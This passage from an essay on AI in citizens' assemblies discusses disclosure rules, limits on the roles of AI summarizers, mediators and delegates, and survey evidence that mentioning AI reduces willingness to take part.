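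Article 50 gives residents no such right. Weinberg would add independent tests of whether summarizing software preserves dissenting and uncommon views as well as people do without it, and would bar software that fails. These tests would catch omissions that no single resident could notice. He also reports that public bodies routinely waive or poorly exercise their rights to audit a supplier's algorithms, so a right that exists only in a contract may not help much.

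Publishing the model's instructions replaces part of mutual justification. The organizers can't rely on a model's own account of why it stressed deliveries over ambulances, but they can show what they told it to do and defend those choices. Weinberg asks for documented methods and platforms the public can audit.

Lazar and Manuali give reasons to think that publishing the model's instructions would help only to a limited extent. When a model combines opinions into a statement, it doesn't follow an explicit rule that people can inspect, and a second run might produce a different statement. A resident who reads "summarize all views fairly" learns nothing about what the model picked up in training. They also warn that people will try to manipulate the model with specially written text when much depends on the result. Published instructions would make that easier. Organizers could wait to publish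 them until comments have closed, but residents would then have no chance to object to the instructions beforehand.

### Three ways to limit the role

Limits on an AI's role make a lack of reciprocity matter less, though they don't replace any one sense of it. Similarly, a court can tolerate a lawyer who won't change sides because a judge decides the case. Proposals differ on where to set the limit.

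Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal decisions. One of their main arguments is that a democratic procedure has to give losers a reason to accept the result. The shop owner can see that she lost a show of hands, but if a model writes the winning compromise, she can't retrace how the model reached it or rule out tampering. They conclude that procedures for reconciling competing interests must be "fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable", and that language models don't meet this standard. They see more promise in the informal public sphere, where a model might reorder a social media feed to stir up less hostility or explain a planning notice to someone who struggles with the national language.

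They also doubt that experiments with AI mediators tell us much about politics, because almost any method looks good when people are calm, have little at stake and are willing to compromise. The participants in those experiments met all three conditions, whereas the shop owner could lose her business.

Lazar and Manuali's boundary between formal and informal settings is hard to apply to a citizens' assembly, which is an official body but only gives advice. They concede that the boundary isn't sharp. They also think models could eventually summarize public consultations well, although those summaries feed into formal decisions. With the Habermas Machine, members choose the final statement by a count that anyone can check, so the objection about opacity applies to the drafting and the predicted rankings but not to the final vote. It may therefore make more sense to keep models out of particular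 steps than out of whole institutions.

In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) value participation for its own sake but hold that democracy also needs delegation, partly because people reasonably differ in how much they want to take part. This gives the nurse some support, although their argument concerns delegation in general, which also lets governments draw on expertise and divide up work.

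In their position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Enríquez and colleagues limit AI by what it does for citizens. Their four principles are that it should:

- preserve people's agency and autonomy;
- encourage mutual respect;
- promote equality and inclusiveness;
- augment active citizenship instead of substituting for it.

They contrast this approach with liquid democracy, in which voters can pass their votes to other people. They also want developers to judge systems by how informed and representative the resulting discussion is, not by how much people use them. None of the principles calls for the AI itself to reciprocate. Under the principle of respect, for example, the AI should encourage citizens to respect each other. These are aims more than rules, so a resident who felt that a mediator had reduced her agency could not tell from them what she could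 demand.

DemocracyNext's limit on AI depends on whether people still practice the skills of deliberation. Chwalisz and colleagues argue that assemblies train seven "deliberative muscles" that weaken without use: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability (sharing feelings and tolerating conflict), collaboration, imagination and facilitation. They borrow the scientist David Krakauer's distinction between tools that strengthen a human ability and tools that replace it. A chatbot that infers a member's position from her age and income replaces self-reflection, while one that asks about her values exercises it. Software that rigidly enforces speaking times, like Stanford's automated moderator with its 45-second turns, replaces facilitation, while private tips to a novice facilitator strengthen that skill.

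The argument fits what practitioners say, but there is little direct evidence for it. Chwalisz and colleagues describe the link between exercising these abilities and reaching better decisions as a hypothesis, and they leave measuring the abilities to future work. Also, a thousand assemblies of 100 members would have trained only 100,000 people worldwide, so automating them could hardly weaken a whole society's ability to deliberate. The loss would be larger if schools, workplaces and associations used the same software, and Chwalisz and colleagues have those settings in mind too.

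The table compares the three positions on four uses of AI. The entries for Enríquez and colleagues apply their general principles.

| Use | Lazar and Manuali | Enríquez and colleagues | Chwalisz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live translation | Useful | Makes discussion more inclusive | Strengthens dialogue |
| Draft summary that members revise | Acceptable once better tests show it is accurate | Acceptable if people approve it | Strengthens collaboration |
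| Consensus statement written by a model | Not as a way to settle a conflict | As one option among several | Weakens vulnerability if people never meet |
| AI delegate | Seems a bad idea, though worth an experiment | Replaces the citizen's own part | Weakens self-reflection and dialogue |

The proposed rules are most alike on translation, which helps people communicate with one another, and on delegates, which remove someone from the discussion. They differ on the group statement, which has the most experimental support of these uses.

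### Whether disclosure keeps people away

Telling people about AI use may have a drawback. For *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 adults in Germany in February 2025. Each person read about six tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarizing contributions or checking facts. The survey randomly attributed three tasks to AI tools and three to people, with otherwise nearly identical wording. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the process to be.

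They were interested 47.4% of the time when people did the task and 40.0% of the time when AI did. They rated the expected quality above the midpoint of the scale 56.9% of the time for people and 47.5% for AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this difference the "AI penalty". Among the 761 respondents who had at least once shown no interest in an AI version, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason and 13% said they preferred dealing with people. (A language model sorted these written answers into categories.)

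If real invitations had the same effect, an organizer who mentioned AI would lose about 16% of the volunteers. Mailing more invitations could replace them, but the group would still be skewed, because the penalty was larger among people who saw AI as risky and smaller among those who saw benefits in it or attributed human qualities to it. This divide exists across education levels and social backgrounds, so a lottery that balances age, gender and schooling could still produce an assembly with too many AI enthusiasts. Organizers could correct for this by asking volunteers what they think of AI and balancing the group on that as well.

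The respondents only read descriptions, and stating interest is very different from giving up four days to attend. People who are already taking part may care less, since labeling ArgumentBot as an AI didn't significantly change its effect. The drawback seems to arise mostly when people decide whether to come.

The survey is a better argument for using less AI, or for offering a table without it, than for telling people less about it. EU law requires disclosure only by the first interaction, so organizers could lawfully recruit people and mention the AI on the opening morning. This would probably fill more seats, but some people would attend who would have refused had they known. It would also confirm the distrust that many respondents mentioned. Chwalisz and colleagues warn that introducing AI where people already distrust it could damage trust in the whole process, and they compare it to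 electronic voting, where a lack of trust held back a technology that already worked.

### Organized publics and power

All of these rules protect individuals in a forum. *AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, challenges the focus on such forums. It argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates on deliberation and random selection because engineers are comfortable treating politics as disinterested people reasoning toward a good answer. In practice, people form their political views in families, churches, unions and parties, and these groups compete for power. Losers accept defeat because their group can compete again, but the members of an assembly chosen by lottery go home afterward and have no next contest.

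One of the essay's examples is the dispute over an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated at first but then had to include patients and donors' families, and it took a decade to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. Another example is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes 46 Islamic centers and community organizations, 500 childcare centers, and many churches. It helped pass a large package of social legislation in 2023, when its allies had a one-seat majority in the state senate.

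Equal rights to contest the AI's summaries would mostly serve people who are already organized. The traders' association on the shopping street can pay someone to read the AI's instructions and contest every summary, which the eleven worried residents in the housing block can't do. The association will also still be lobbying the council next year, long after the assembly's 36 members have dispersed.

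The best reply is that those eleven residents are also a reason to hold an assembly. They have no association, so competition between organized groups would probably leave them out, whereas a lottery can at least reach people like them. The essay accepts that occasional deliberation can supplement political competition, though not replace it, and calls the Habermas Machine "genuinely new". It also overstates how far deliberation requires people to set aside their interests. The shop owner's deliveries are an interest, and she contributes by explaining them, much as Young would have wanted.

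This reply doesn't explain who will make the council act on the recommendations. An assembly has no votes to withhold, and a government can ignore it with few consequences. The rules could partly address this by letting any local group, such as a tenants' association, inspect the AI's instructions and contest its output on behalf of residents, both during the assembly and afterward. A small public grant would help groups that can't afford the work.

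### The rules on the shopping street

Suppose the town is in the EU and uses AI in all four roles. The AI participant opens by saying that it is an AI, that the organizers run it and that it has no vote. A named facilitator is responsible for what the AI says and passes corrections from one table to the others. The organizers publish the list of arguments it draws on and cap the length of its messages to limit its persuasive advantage.

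The difficulty for the mediator comes when the council publishes the group statement, because the law requires a label unless a qualified person has reviewed the text. The members have ranked the drafts and voted, but the European Commission expects a reviewer to have relevant knowledge and professional judgment, and 36 residents chosen by lottery may not qualify. The traffic engineer could check the facts with a member of the organizers' staff, but the exemption would lapse if someone had the AI improve the substance of the text after they signed off. It is simpler to label the statement, report the members' vote and name the person who will explain why an objection was left out.

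The summarizer has the fewest legal requirements, at least when its work goes only to the council. Under the guidelines, an organization's internal texts don't count as published, so a summary that only councillors read needs no visible label, even though it may affect the decision more than anything on the town's website. The duty to announce an AI also doesn't cover transcription software on the tables, although data protection law may apply to the recordings. The town should therefore make its own rule that councillors may not rely on a summary until residents have had a chance to read and correct it.

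The nurse's delegate has to disclose more than the other systems. Under the guidelines, an AI agent should reveal both that it is an AI and whom it acts for. The father then knows whose view he is hearing and whom he needs to convince. But this disclosure also exposes the nurse, who may have told the delegate things she wouldn't say under her own name, so she should see what the delegate will share before it joins.

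The guidelines also call for an agent to remind its user at key steps that it is an AI, including when it relies on another AI's output rather than a person's. The delegate's messages to the nurse could also give the source of each argument, so she would know whether she was reading a father's account of his daughter's accident or another delegate's guess about what parents fear.
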